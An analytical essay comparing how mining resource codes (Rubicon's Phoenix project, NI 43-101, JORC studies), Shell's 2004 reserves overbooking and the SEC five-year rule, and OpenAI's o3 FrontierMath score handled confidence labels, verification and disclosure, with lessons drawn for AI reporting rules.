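The figures for 2018 and 2019 come from The Northern Miner's *Rubicon begins PEA for Phoenix*. From 2018 on, the higher-confidence categories grew while the inferred category shrank, as should happen when a company drills between its existing holes and upgrades the material.

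The rows aren't fully comparable because the 2019 estimate used a lower cut-off, which includes more rock. That cut-off was 3 grams per tonne, according to Global Mining Review's *Rubicon Minerals provides updated Mineral Resource Estimate for Phoenix Gold project*. SRK had also calculated its own models at 3 grams, which gave 1.27 million indicated ounces in 2013 and 132,000 in 2016. At that cut-off, the 2019 figure was less than half of the 2013 estimate and more than four times the 2016 one. The 2016 estimate now looks too low, as the 2013 one looked too high, but nobody will know the true amount until the deposit is mined.

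In a larger trial in 2018, Rubicon mined and milled 32,551 tonnes and got 13.8% more gold than the 2018 model predicted, according to The Northern Miner's *Test mining validates Rubicon’s resource for Phoenix*. The trial had the same limitation as the first stope in 2015, because it sampled only a small part of a deposit of several million tonnes. Rubicon began its feasibility study in 2020, after its mill had stood mostly idle for more than four years.

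### A confidence label is not an error rate

An investor who read in 2013 that Phoenix had 1.13 million indicated ounces learned that SRK had a middling level of confidence in that figure, but not how often estimates labeled "indicated" turn out to be right.

To find that out, someone would have to collect many indicated estimates, wait for companies to mine the rock, and count how many estimates came within, say, 15% of what the mines produced. If nine in ten did, the label "indicated" would have a tested error rate, and an expert whose estimates did much worse would stand out. The Canadian rule doesn't require this count. The expert chooses the category, a decision that Bernier and colleagues describe as "typically a subjective concept".

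The meaning of "indicated" changed even within this one deposit. The old Rubicon used drill holes about 50 metres apart for indicated material. In 2016 SRK required data from at least three holes spread around the block of rock being classified, which in practice meant holes about 20 metres apart. Golder's standard was 30 metres. All three standards could comply with the code, because the right spacing depends on how erratic the gold is, and the experts had changed their minds about that.

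The indicated ounces also fell by more than the inferred ones, although indicated estimates are supposed to be more reliable. Anyone who used the categories to judge which figure was likelier to fall sharply would have judged wrongly. Some rock that SRK called indicated in 2013 may simply have moved down to inferred, though, and one deposit can't show that the ranking is useless in general.

The signatures did not help with accuracy either. SRK owned no stake in Rubicon, and licensed professionals had to answer for its work. They may well have interpreted the data they had reasonably, but the firm still cut its own indicated figure by 91% in under three years. Honest, qualified experts can be badly wrong, though their signatures are still useful because investors know whom to hold responsible.

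An AI code that asked developers to mark their claims "high" or "moderate" confidence would start with the same weakness, but it could probably fix it sooner for some claims. Outsiders can rerun a capability test in days, and they can check whether a promised data centre has power on the promised date, so a record of right and wrong claims could build up in a few years. That record would be much harder to build for claims that a model lacks some dangerous ability, because a failure might stay hidden for a long time.

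### Eighty-six other reports

Phoenix is well known because it failed so badly. An estimate that turns out 5% too high attracts little attention, and a collection of notorious cases would make any reporting system look bad. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *CSA Staff Notice 43-311 Review of Mineral Resource Estimates in Technical Reports* (June 2020) covers a broader sample of 86 technical reports. Regulators in British Columbia, Ontario and Quebec chose the reports to reflect the mix of Canadian mining companies and scored each on 33 points, finishing in late 2018. To check consistency, staff in different provinces rescored three of the reports without seeing the original marks, and the scores were close.

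The reports were weakest on risk. More than 40% gave incomplete information about the risks specific to their project, and some offered only generic warnings about the mining industry. More than 35% did not adequately show how the estimate would change with a different cut-off grade. More than 20% did not fully explain how the qualified person had verified the data, rising to almost 30% where much of the data came from a previous owner. Over 20% left gaps in the assumptions about costs, metal recovery or other limits on whether anyone could mine the deposit at a profit. Between 15% and 20% did not fully explain how the qualified person had tested the model or chosen the categories.

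Ten companies had to amend and refile their reports. Six reports needed better disclosure. In the other four, the regulators objected to the professional practice behind the estimate, and the estimate had to change. One company moved material to a lower category, one reduced its tonnage or grade, one recalculated everything, and one withdrew its estimate.

The regulators checked documents and did not drill, so they could catch an estimate that its own report failed to support, but not a well-argued one that was wrong about the ground. Four out of 86 therefore should not be read as an error rate of about 5%. The reports did best at explaining their geological models, with more than 85% adequate on every point, but the geological model is what failed at Phoenix. Regulators had also reviewed an earlier report on Phoenix. Rubicon Minerals' *Amended NI 43-101 Technical Report for Rubicon's Phoenix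 Gold Project* announced that the company expected to amend that report after questions from British Columbia's commission.

The sample also left out any property that already had an economic study, including projects like Phoenix, where a company is closest to spending large sums.

Following every estimate through to production would be better, but it would introduce another bias, because companies build mines where the estimates look best. Suppose ten deposits each hold a million ounces, and honest estimates of them range from half a million to a million and a half. If investors fund only the three with the highest estimates, all three mines will produce less than estimated, even though the ten estimates were right on average. This may explain some of the shortfall at Phoenix. A fair test of a code would also need the estimates for deposits that were never mined, but nobody learns how much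 those deposits held.

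## Australia's JORC Code and what studies of it found

Much of the design of Canada's rule came from Australia, where listed companies had been reporting under a common code since 1989. That code also goes back to a market mania. In September 1969 a small company called Poseidon struck nickel at Windarra in Western Australia. Its shares rose from about 80 cents at the start of that month to A$280 the following February. Promoters floated other exploration companies that had little more than a lease near another company's nickel, and many people who bought late lost nearly everything. Unlike Bre-X, Poseidon had a real deposit, but the ore was poorer than investors had hoped.

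In 1971 the mining industry and its professional bodies set up the Joint Ore Reserves Committee, or JORC. According to JORC (2024), the consultation draft of the code's next edition, the committee issued several sets of recommendations before it published a code in 1989. Australia's stock exchange added the code to its listing rules the same year, according to JORC's website, and New Zealand's exchange followed in 1992. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *No JORCing matter* explains that companies must follow the code in prospectuses, takeover documents, investor presentations and websites as well as in formal reports.

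Sources differ on when the code began to require an expert's signature. *Independently-certified industry-specific disclosures to the capital market* (Katselas, Sidhu and colleagues, 2018), the draft of the main academic study of the code, dates the requirement to the 2004 edition. That must be too late, because Canada's task force was already copying the requirement in 1998.

### What the 2012 edition added

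Since 1992 the code has included a checklist, called Table 1, of things an expert should consider, from drilling method and sample security to costs and permits. The 2012 edition lengthened the list and put it on an "if not, why not" basis, so a company must publicly address each relevant item or explain why it hasn't.

The new edition also required companies to complete a pre-feasibility or feasibility study before declaring a reserve, and to review their resources and reserves every year. The 2004 edition had required only an appropriate study. Katselas and colleagues also list the expert's consent to the announcement as an addition, but the scoring sheet in their appendix lists consent under the 2004 edition too. The new edition became compulsory on 1 December 2013, except for the study requirement, which started a year later.

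### Two geologists and 100 announcements

To find out whether reporting improved, Katselas and colleagues hired two experienced geologists to mark 50 announcements from 2011 and 50 from 2014, with no company appearing twice in the same year. They oversampled announcements with large share price reactions. For each year, they took 15 from the tenth with the worst reactions, 15 from the tenth with the best, and 20 from the middle, where the price hardly moved.

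The geologists separately scored three parts of each announcement from 1 (minimum) to 3 (excellent) and rated their confidence in each score.

| Average mark | First geologist, 2011 | First geologist, 2014 | Second geologist, 2011 | Second geologist, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the code | 1.74 | 2.21 | 1.87 | 1.94 |
| Scientific rigour | 1.68 | 2.21 | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| Clear communication | 1.98 | 2.17 | 1.97 | 2.05 |

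All six averages went up. The first geologist's increases were statistically significant, but the second geologist's were small enough to be chance. When Katselas and colleagues weighted each mark by the geologist's confidence in it, the second geologist's increases became significant too. So the second geologist's confidence in the marks mostly rose, while the marks themselves did not rise much. That may still be an improvement, since a fuller announcement is easier to judge.

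The combined scores make the change look bigger. In the draft, the first geologist's overall average rises from 1.44 to 2.00 and the second's from 1.67 to 1.98, and both increases are highly significant. But some announcements gave the geologists too little information to mark every part, and the totals match exactly those obtained by counting each missing part as zero. There were many more gaps in 2011 than in 2014. The second geologist left compliance unmarked for ten of the 2011 announcements and for none from 2014. Without the zeros, the overall increases shrink to about 0.41 and 0.09. A zero is defensible if the announcement contained nothing to assess, but then much of the measured improvement comes from companies filling gaps, and less of it from better reporting of what they already covered.

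The two geologists also disagreed about which companies had improved. The first geologist's compliance score for the smallest quarter of companies rose from 1.67 to 2.28, the largest gain of any size group. The second scored that group slightly lower than before, 1.91 against 1.95, and saw the most progress among mid-sized companies. They often disagreed even about a project's stage, which an announcement should make clear. Both found that early-stage projects had improved the most.

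The published version, *Independently Certified Industry‐specific Disclosures to the Capital Market* (Katselas, Sidhu and colleagues, 2019), attributes the disagreement to the uncertainty in the projects and the difficulty of interpreting the reports. That seems right, and it is awkward for a code meant to inform investors, most of whom are not geologists. Grading AI companies' safety reports could run into the same problem, since a single grader's marks could show a large improvement where a second, equally qualified grader would find almost none.

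The geologists knew the date of each announcement and which edition applied to it, so expecting the new edition to help could have biased their marks. JORC and one of its parent institutes had helped find the geologists, with advice from Peter Stoker, who chaired JORC when the project began.

### Prices, spreads and leaks

The second half of the study covers share prices and trading between 2003 and 2014. Katselas and colleagues calculated each share's abnormal return, the part of its daily movement that the mining index doesn't explain. They squared it so that rises and falls would count equally, then summed the squares over three periods around each announcement.

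| Period | Under the 2004 edition | Under the 2012 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 2 days before | 0.070 | 0.104 | +49% |
| Day before to day after | 0.015 | 0.024 | +62% |
| 2 to 10 days after | 0.035 | 0.052 | +49% |

They saw the middle row as a good sign, because a bigger reaction suggests that announcements contain more information. The first row worried them, because unusual movement before an announcement suggests that somebody already knows what is in it.

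Mining shares may also just have become more volatile. Squared returns grew by 49% in the weeks before and after the announcement, when the company had published nothing new, which corresponds to price movements about 22% larger. The share of total squared returns that fell on the three announcement days rose only slightly, from 12.6% under the old edition to 13.5% under the new one. For large companies, the reaction to announcements hardly grew.

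Trading volumes give stronger evidence of leaks. Under the old edition, unusual trading built up for at least ten days before announcements that moved the price. Katselas and colleagues put the build-up at 200% ahead of bad news and 160% ahead of good. Bird, Grosse and Yeung (2013), whom they cite, had also found that news leaked before Australian mining announcements. Under the new edition, the build-up before good news began only in the last two days, while the build-up before bad news remained. Good news may now leak less, or people with inside knowledge may have learned to buy earlier and more quietly.

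Around announcements, the average bid–ask spread, which is the gap between the price buyers offer and the price sellers ask, rose from 4.7% of the share price to 14.3%. At small companies it rose from 10% to 20%. Traders widen the spread when shares are hard to sell or when they fear that the other side knows more than they do. A longer checklist seems far from enough to explain a tripling, and thin trading probably accounts for a good deal of it. In 2014, shares in the smallest 30% of mining companies traded about once a day.

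Katselas and colleagues therefore used a model to isolate the part of the spread that protects traders against better-informed people, and used it to estimate the chance of trading with one. Among the largest tenth of companies, the estimate fell from 1.9% in 2011 to about 0.1% in 2014. Among the rest, it started at 1.7% and did not change significantly. If the new edition reduced insiders' advantage, it did so at the companies that analysts already followed closely, and not at small explorers, whose value can depend on a single deposit.

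### Delay as a cost of verification

A stricter code could make leaks worse by slowing announcements down. When a drill hole strikes rich ore, the drillers, the laboratory, the company's managers and its consultants soon know. If the expert needs three more weeks to work through the checklist, they all have three more weeks to trade or talk. Katselas and colleagues call this a "chilling" effect. Sidhu had earlier reported a similar effect in the United States, where a regulation barring companies from briefing analysts privately increased informed trading.

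The explanation is plausible, but they inferred the delay from the leaks and the spreads and did not time the gap between a discovery and its announcement. A delay would also make the one result that looked favourable harder to interpret, because a price may jump further either when the announcement is more informative or when the company held the news back for longer and more of it came out at once.

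Canada allows companies 45 days after an announcement to file the technical report. An Australian company has to publish its checklist answers with the announcement, so investors get the number and its basis together, but later. A reporting rule for AI test scores would face the same choice between delaying the score and delaying the details behind it. If a developer had to wait for an outside expert's approval, employees and business partners would know the result long before the public did. If it could publish the score first, news coverage would already have shaped opinion before anybody saw how the developer ran the test.

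### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

Katselas and colleagues compared two periods, but much besides the code changed between them. The mining boom ended. The stock exchange rewrote its rules for mining companies at the same time as the code changed, so nobody can separate the effects of the two. Some companies also adopted the new edition early. The study requirement for reserves, perhaps the most demanding addition, took effect only in the last month of the last year studied, so the results provide almost no evidence about its effect.

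A comparison with Canadian explorers, which had no new code in 2012, would have helped show whether the Australian code caused spreads to widen. The code would be an unlikely cause if spreads had widened just as much in Canada, but the case against it would be much stronger if they had widened only in Australia.

Neither half of the study tests whether the estimates were accurate. There is little evidence on that, and nobody appears to have compared estimates from before and after 2012 with what the mines later produced. So 37 years after the code was adopted, there is still no proof that it has reduced inflated claims.

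The costs are no better measured. Before the 2012 edition took effect, some people in the industry argued that its stricter rules on production targets would make it harder for small explorers to raise money. Similar complaints came up when JORC consulted on its next edition. JORC (2025), a summary of the responses, reports objections that annual reviews would burden smaller companies, that these companies would have to spend time and money hiring specialists, and that collecting several experts' consents would delay sensitive announcements. Most respondents were technical professionals, including many who would have to do the extra work and take the blame for mistakes. Only 9% of responses came from exploration companies.

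On this evidence, the 2012 edition probably made announcements more complete and somewhat easier for an expert to judge, but it may also have slowed them down. The benefit is modest, though still worthwhile if compliance takes each company a few weeks of a geologist's time.

### The next edition

JORC began reviewing the 2012 edition with a survey in late 2020. It expected to release a public draft in 2022 but did not do so until August 2024. The draft drew more than 8,200 comments from 161 respondents, many of whom found it too long. By September 2025 the committee had cut the draft from 221 clauses to 177 and halved the checklist.

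The cuts removed some bad ideas. The 2024 draft had a section on risk that covered opportunities as well as threats, and respondents feared that companies would use it to advertise gains they couldn't support. JORC replaced it with a discussion of uncertainties. Under the existing definition of an inferred resource, companies must expect the majority of it to reach the indicated category with more drilling. The draft would have lowered this to a portion, but the committee restored the old wording after objections.

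The 2025 draft also narrowed the expert's responsibility to the exploration results, exploration targets, resources and reserves in an announcement, excluding management's comments and aspirations around them. An AI developer's launch announcement similarly mixes test scores with predictions about what the model will do for science, and an expert could reasonably sign only for the scores.

The most contested proposal concerns the experts, who at present largely decide for themselves whether their five years of experience are relevant to the deposit. The 2024 draft would have required them to lodge a CV on JORC's website before signing anything, and to complete an induction in the code. The committee dropped the induction but kept the CV requirement. Filov, Harrison and Barrett (2025) report in *Latest updates to the next version of the JORC Code* that JORC preferred this to the exams or full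 registration that some other countries use. All three authors work at Allens, the law firm leading JORC's legal review.

Some respondents wanted the CVs published, while others worried about privacy or pointed out that nobody would independently check them. An unchecked CV is a weak safeguard, but if it is public, a rival geologist can notice, for example, that the expert on an erratic gold deposit has spent their career in coal. By March 2026 the committee had renamed the CV a "Record of Relevant Experience", and JORC was waiting for a privacy review before settling the design, so it is still uncertain how much the public will see.

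In May 2026 JORC announced a new chair, Graham Jeffress, and described the review as nearing completion. AusIMM's *An update on the JORC Code Review*, a notice from one of the parent institutes, advertised a webinar for 20 August on "the direction of changes to date", which suggests the code wasn't finished. The committee had apparently not published a final version by early December 2026, so the 2012 edition still applies. Once a final version is published, the stock exchange must consult on its own rules. HopgoodGanim Lawyers expect the approvals to go as far as the finance minister, followed by a transition of about a year. The new edition probably won't become mandatory before 2028.

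### Reconciliation as a rule

The most useful change in the draft new edition may be a very short section that would require companies to compare an estimate with an earlier one and with what the mine produced, and to explain which modifying factors had changed. The 2012 edition does not expressly require either comparison, according to the National Law Review. Many respondents welcomed the section, but others thought it could be onerous. Some said that the stock exchange's rules contain no such requirement, while the National Law Review maintains that they already do. Those who disagreed may have had different comparisons in mind, since comparing this year's estimate with last year's is much less work than tracing ore from the geological model through the pit and the mill.

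If every mine published how its estimates compared with production in a consistent form, someone could calculate the error rates that the confidence categories lack. The draft only asks each company to explain its own differences, so someone else would have to combine those explanations. Most explorers never open a mine, so they would only compare one estimate with another.

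## Shell's 2004 reserves restatement and the five-year rule for oil

Bre-X and Rubicon were small companies that each depended on a single deposit. Royal Dutch/Shell was one of the world's largest oil companies when it admitted in 2004 that almost a quarter of its proved reserves did not meet the definition of "proved".

Oil companies sort their reserves into proved, probable and possible. Like mining's categories, these rank quantities by confidence and include only what a company can profitably extract, but mining has no equivalent of possible reserves, the weakest grade. Until 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally allowed only proved reserves in oil companies' filings.

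Between January and May 2004, Shell removed 4.47 billion barrels of oil equivalent, a unit that converts gas into the amount of oil with the same energy, from the proved category. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004) puts this at 23% of the proved reserves reported for the end of 2002. Shell settled without admitting or denying the order's findings. Britain's regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), put the figure at about 25% in a press release reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Fines Shell £17,000,000 For Market Abuse* (2004). Shell had originally reported about 19.4 billion barrels, which supports the lower figure.

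Investors paid close attention to Shell's *reserves replacement ratio*, which is the proved reserves a company adds in a year divided by what it produces. A company with a ratio below 100% is using up its reserves faster than it replaces them.

| Year | Excess in proved reserves (billion barrels) | Replacement ratio as reported | Replacement ratio as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3.78 | 182% | 134% |
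| 1999 | 4.58 | 56% | −5% |
| 2000 | 4.84 | 69% | 50% |
| 2001 | 4.53 | 74% | 97% |
| 2002 | 4.47 | 117% | 121% |

Over the five years, the ratio fell from 100% to about 80%. Overbooking improves the ratio only while the excess is growing. Once the excess began to shrink in 2001, Shell reported worse ratios than it had achieved. An executive who booked reserves early got credit for them and left a successor to make up the shortfall.

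The correction cut Shell's estimate of the value of its future production by only 9%, presumably because many of the removed barrels were years from being sold. Shell predicted in *The report to the Group Audit Committee and the reserves recategorisation review* (2004) that it would book about 85% of the removed barrels again within a decade. Most of the oil and gas probably existed, unlike the gold at Busang, but Shell had counted it too early.

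### Gorgon, Nigeria and Oman

Three countries accounted for between half and 90% of the excess, depending on the year. In Australia, Shell booked more than 550 million barrels in 1997 for Gorgon, an offshore gas field discovered in 1980. A possible buyer had shown interest, but Shell had no sales contract or firm development plan and had not made a final decision to invest. Asian demand then collapsed. When new technical work in 1999 suggested that the field held more gas, Shell did not book the extra because there was no market for it, but it kept the original booking. None of its partners had booked any proved reserves there. By late 2002 Shell's own staff were calling Gorgon "dodgy", but one manager later said that removing it had been "too big to swallow".

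Shell could produce its booked Nigerian reserves before its licences expired only if output rose sharply. In January 2000, managers were warned in a presentation that more than 600 million barrels depended on unrealistic forecasts, which seemed "reverse engineered" to support the reserves figure. The presentation also included a calculated replacement ratio of 37% for 1999, but the managers rejected that number and reported 56%. They stopped booking new reserves in the Nigerian business but removed none of the old ones. By November 2003, a review team had found 750 million barrels with no project in the business plan to produce them, and another 800 million whose projects were not far enough advanced.

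Shell's Omani affiliate raised its reserve estimates at the end of 2000, which added 251 million barrels to Shell's share. Within months, production began to fall steeply. With Shell's encouragement, the affiliate adopted what the SEC calls an "aspirational" forecast to keep the reserves on its books. Shell eventually removed 393 million barrels of Omani reserves, 249 million of which were not tied to any identified project.

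### Shell's own version of the rule

US law defined proved reserves as quantities that data show "with reasonable certainty" to be recoverable under existing economic and operating conditions. Shell's engineers followed looser internal guidelines. Until September 2003, these required neither an existing market for the oil or gas nor a commitment to develop a new field. Shell also used the guidelines to urge staff to "exert caution" about removing reserves, to keep the total from fluctuating.

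A change in 1998 added even more barrels, over 1.2 billion in four years. Shell's replacement ratio had trailed its competitors' for several years, and it told local units to raise proved reserves in mature fields to the most likely estimate. This was defensible in principle, because American competitors also used single best estimates. But some units, particularly in Nigeria, skipped the analysis needed to justify the increase. Shell's only public disclosure of the change was a sentence stating that "estimation methods have been refined during 1998".

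SEC staff did not spell out the need for a development commitment until 2000 and 2001, after Shell had booked Gorgon. Davis Polk, the law firm that Shell's audit committee hired to investigate, did not accept this as an excuse and concluded that Gorgon had never met the standard of reasonable certainty. Walter van de Vijver, who took over the exploration and production division in 2001, also objected when colleagues considered blaming a better understanding of the rules, and wrote that he would not accept "cover-up stories".

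### One part-time auditor

Shell relied on a single internal auditor to check its reserves worldwide. He was a retired Shell engineer who worked part-time, had no staff and visited each local unit about once every four years. He reported to the managers whose figures he checked and could not make them follow the rules. Between January 1999 and September 2003, he gave no unit an "unsatisfactory" rating.

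He did warn about Nigeria in several annual reports. But he sometimes left doubtful bookings in place because he was more optimistic than the local managers, and sometimes advised them to submit development plans they were unlikely to carry out. He later told investigators that he should have been more forceful about SEC rules, though "it would probably have cost me my job in those days".

Shell also counted reserves in the scorecards it used to set pay. Davis Polk considered it irrelevant whether this materially affected anyone's pay, because employees had come to see it as an important influence on behaviour. It recommended removing reserves from the scorecards, at least until better controls had worked for a while. The recommendation is sensible, but it is weak evidence that bonuses caused the overbooking. The managers had other reasons to want a high ratio, including the share price and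 their reputations.

### Two years of warnings

In February 2002, van de Vijver's division told Shell's top executives that 2.3 billion barrels of reserves might not comply with SEC rules or might not be producible before licences expired, but the executives removed none of them. That May the chairman, Philip Watts, who had run the division when Shell booked Gorgon, asked van de Vijver to leave "no stone unturned" in getting the year's replacement ratio above 100%. In September, Shell booked another 380 million barrels at Kashagan, a field in Kazakhstan where it did not expect to make a final investment decision before 2003.

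In November 2003, van de Vijver told Watts that he was "sick and tired about lying about the extent of our reserves issues". A month later, his staff sent him a memo advising that if the figures were materially wrong, Shell had to tell investors immediately. He called the memo "absolute dynamite" and wrote that it should be destroyed, but the company's lawyers kept it.

Shell's outside directors also received incomplete information. Staff told the audit committee in October 2003 that gas burned on site, which Shell didn't count as reserves, might offset much or all of the excess. They did not mention that they had just cut their estimate of that gas from about a billion barrels to 300 million, or that the auditor had finally rated Nigeria unsatisfactory.

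Shell Transport, the British parent company, lost about £2.9 billion in market value on the day of the first announcement. Watts and van de Vijver resigned in March 2004. Shell paid a US penalty of $120 million and a British fine of £17 million. In *Letter from Sir Philip Watts to the FSA* (2004), published by Mondaq, Watts's lawyers complained that the FSA's findings identified and prejudiced him without giving him a fair chance to respond. In the Los Angeles Times article *Shell Execs Knew Reserves Were Overstated*, van de Vijver's lawyer said that Davis Polk had left out his client's "extraordinary efforts". The FSA ended its enquiries into individuals without further action, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Closes Enquiries Into Shell Individuals* (2005).

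The word "proved" had one legal definition throughout. That definition failed to constrain Shell because the company wrote its own interpretation, and the auditor paid as much attention to the interpretation as to the law. A more detailed definition would probably have helped only if someone with the time and authority to overrule the managers had applied it. Canada's mining rule mostly lets established producers use their own staff as the accountable experts, but Shell had a very long production record and still needed an independent check. After the scandal, Shell moved its reserves auditors out of the exploration and production division, gave them more staff and brought in outside engineers.

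### The five-year rule

In December 2008 the SEC adopted its first overhaul of the oil rules in about thirty years. The overhaul took effect in 2010, and much of it loosened the rules. The SEC's *Modernization of Oil and Gas Reporting* (2009) replaced the single-day, year-end price with a 12-month average, broadened the technologies companies could rely on and let them disclose probable and possible reserves. The SEC had asked for comments on requiring independent assessments of reserves but left that choice to companies. In *SEC Finalizes Revisions to Oil and Gas Requirements* (2009), Davis Polk noted that many of the changes gave companies more latitude to call reserves proved.

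The new time limit was stricter. It applies to *undeveloped* reserves, which a company expects to produce mainly from wells it has not yet drilled. An undrilled location counts only if the company has adopted a development plan that schedules drilling within five years, unless "specific circumstances" justify a longer period. Companies generally count the five years from when they first book the reserves, so they can't restart the count every year. If large quantities in one field or country stay undeveloped for five years or more, the company must explain why, according to the SEC's *Oil and Gas Reporting Modernization*, a guide for small companies.

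Suppose a company has 600 million barrels of developed reserves. It also books 150 million barrels that it can reach with new wells nearby and 250 million in a remote gas field where it plans to drill in year 5. It produces 50 million barrels a year and discovers nothing new.

| End of year | Developed | Nearby wells | Remote gas field | Total proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 150 | 250 | 1,000 |
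| 3 | 600 | 0 | 250 | 850 |
| 4 | 550 | 0 | 0 | 550 |

By the end of year 3, the company has drilled the nearby wells, so those barrels have become developed reserves and replaced the 150 million it has produced. In year 4 it postpones drilling at the gas field to year 8. Unless an exception applies, it must immediately remove the field's 250 million barrels from its reserves, which reduces the total from 800 million to 550 million. The company has no new geological information about the field, and it can book the gas again once it has a firm plan to drill within the five-year limit.

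Under this rule, Shell could not have booked Gorgon in 1997, because it had no firm development plan. If Shell had adopted one just to book the field, the time limit would still have forced it to remove the field by the end of 2002, more than a year before it did. The rule would have been less useful in Nigeria and Oman, where much of the problem was optimistic forecasts for fields already in production.

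### Objections from the shale industry

Continental Resources' *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Definition of Undeveloped Oil and Gas Reserves* (2019) contains the most detailed criticism of the five-year rule, though the company is a shale producer with a direct interest in changing it. Shale companies may drill thousands of wells across one continuous formation, which can take far longer than five years even when the geology is well understood. Shale supplied about 10% of US natural gas production in 2008 and 68% in 2017, so the rule now affects far more of the industry than it did when the SEC wrote it. The international petroleum engineers' standard also uses five years, but only as a benchmark that companies can exceed if they justify it.

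Continental also argued that the limit wrongly treats timing as a measure of certainty. A company may be confident that the oil is there and profitable, but have to call it probable because drilling is six years away. Most companies apparently prefer to leave such oil out. Continental checked the latest annual reports of 33 companies and found none that disclosed probable or possible reserves. It also warned that, to avoid losing proved reserves, companies might drill before pipelines were ready, because lenders often base credit limits on those reserves.

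The SEC had heard similar objections before it adopted the rule. Shell argued that removing these reserves would put shareholders at a significant disadvantage, while Exxon opposed any fixed deadline and thought existing internal-control laws were enough to prevent abuse. The SEC responded by widening the exception, which had originally covered only "unusual" circumstances, and said it did not mean to exclude projects that typically take longer than five years. According to Continental, SEC staff have since accepted only delays caused by outside constraints, which rules out most shale drilling schedules.

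SEC staff asked Continental how reserves due for drilling in years six to ten could be as certain as those due sooner. The company replied that the later reserves would have to pass the same geological and economic tests. That is only a partial answer, because over ten years prices can fall, money can run out and managers can change their minds. Continental also proposed an alternative, a ten-year limit for shale. This would keep a firm deadline, but a company could report undrilled reserves for much longer before missing it. A separate line for reserves scheduled after year five would show investors the extra oil without mixing it with the rest.

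Continental estimated that either of its proposals would have raised its own proved reserves by 16% in 2018, and the undeveloped part by 28%. It also cited work by Enrique Morales and John Lee, an engineer who had advised the SEC during the 2008 reform. They compared companies that report under both American and other standards. After adjusting for other differences, they found that undeveloped gas reserves were 22% higher under the international standard at BG Group and 49% higher at Gazprom Neft. At Canadian Natural Resources, the figure was only 2% higher under the Canadian standard.

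These numbers measure how much the American rules leave out for a handful of companies, but not whether leaving it out was a mistake. Finding out would require tracking the excluded locations and counting how many the companies eventually drilled, and nobody appears to have published such a study. The SEC had apparently not acted on the petition by early December 2026, though it began a wider review of its disclosure rules in January, according to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026).

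Under a similar limit for planned data centres, a company might count a site's gigawatts only if it had adopted a construction plan and expected power within, say, three years of first announcing the site. If the date slipped past the limit, the capacity would drop out of the total until the company had a firm plan to finish within the limit or the site was running. Outsiders could easily check this, but the rule would exclude some sound projects held up by slow grid connections. A company with no intention of building could also count a site for up to three years, unless someone independent examined the plan at the start.

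## OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath score

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, could solve more than a quarter of FrontierMath, a test of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Until then no model had solved more than about 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and within days Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, ran it on the released model, which solved about 10%.

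Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the first figure during a livestream, saying that with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings, we're able to get over 25%," according to a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana reprinted. *Test-time compute* is the computing a model uses while it works on an answer. More of it lets a model reason for longer or try more approaches. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch later measured, but Chen quoted the higher one. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports the second figure, which Epoch published on 18 April.

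### What changed between December and April

Epoch AI didn't take part in OpenAI's test, so it can only suggest why the results differ. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page on Epoch's methods, says OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software and tools around a model) or allowed more computing. The results may also differ because OpenAI used a set of 180 problems and Epoch used a later set of 290.

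The change of problems probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If all 180 had stayed in the larger set, the same system would have scored at least 45 out of 290, or 16%, even if it solved none of the new problems. Epoch had made ten problems public and stopped scoring them. If o3 had solved all ten, it would still have had 35 correct answers, or 12%. That is close to Epoch's result, but o3 would have had to fail all of the 100 or more added problems.

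ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, gives better evidence about the model and the computing budget. OpenAI invited the nonprofit behind it, the ARC Prize Foundation, to test o3 before the December announcement. The early version scored 76% on the foundation's semi-private puzzles with limited computing and 88% with far more. In April the released o3 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the released o3 was a different model and that customers could not buy the amount of computing the early version had used. OpenAI had also trained the early version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released one directly on the puzzles.

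The cost of the December runs suggests how far their settings were from ordinary use. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, notes that the cheaper of two runs on 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle, and scored 82.8%. The other run used about 172 times as much computing and scored 91.5%, less than nine percentage points higher. OpenAI did not disclose what that run cost, but at the same price per unit of computing it would have cost about $1.15 million, or $2,900 a puzzle.

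Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released model to be cheaper and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology. That is sensible for a product, and OpenAI probably did score over 25% in December. But it used a system that nobody could buy, and no outsider has been able to repeat the test on it. OpenAI also reported a higher score than Epoch measured for a smaller model, o3-mini (32% against 11%), according to the essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*.

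### An exam that OpenAI owned

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch was still finalising those 50 at the time, and OpenAI would get the questions but not the answers. When OpenAI announced o3's score, it already owned the problems and had access to the solutions, and it had scored the model itself.

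The public learned of the funding on the day of the o3 announcement, and of OpenAI's access to the problems only a month later. The details came out after a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong, an online forum, that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying. Epoch says its contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before naming OpenAI publicly as the sponsor. Epoch asked for permission before it launched the test in November 2024 and got it shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was involved, and Epoch accepts that it should have told all of them.

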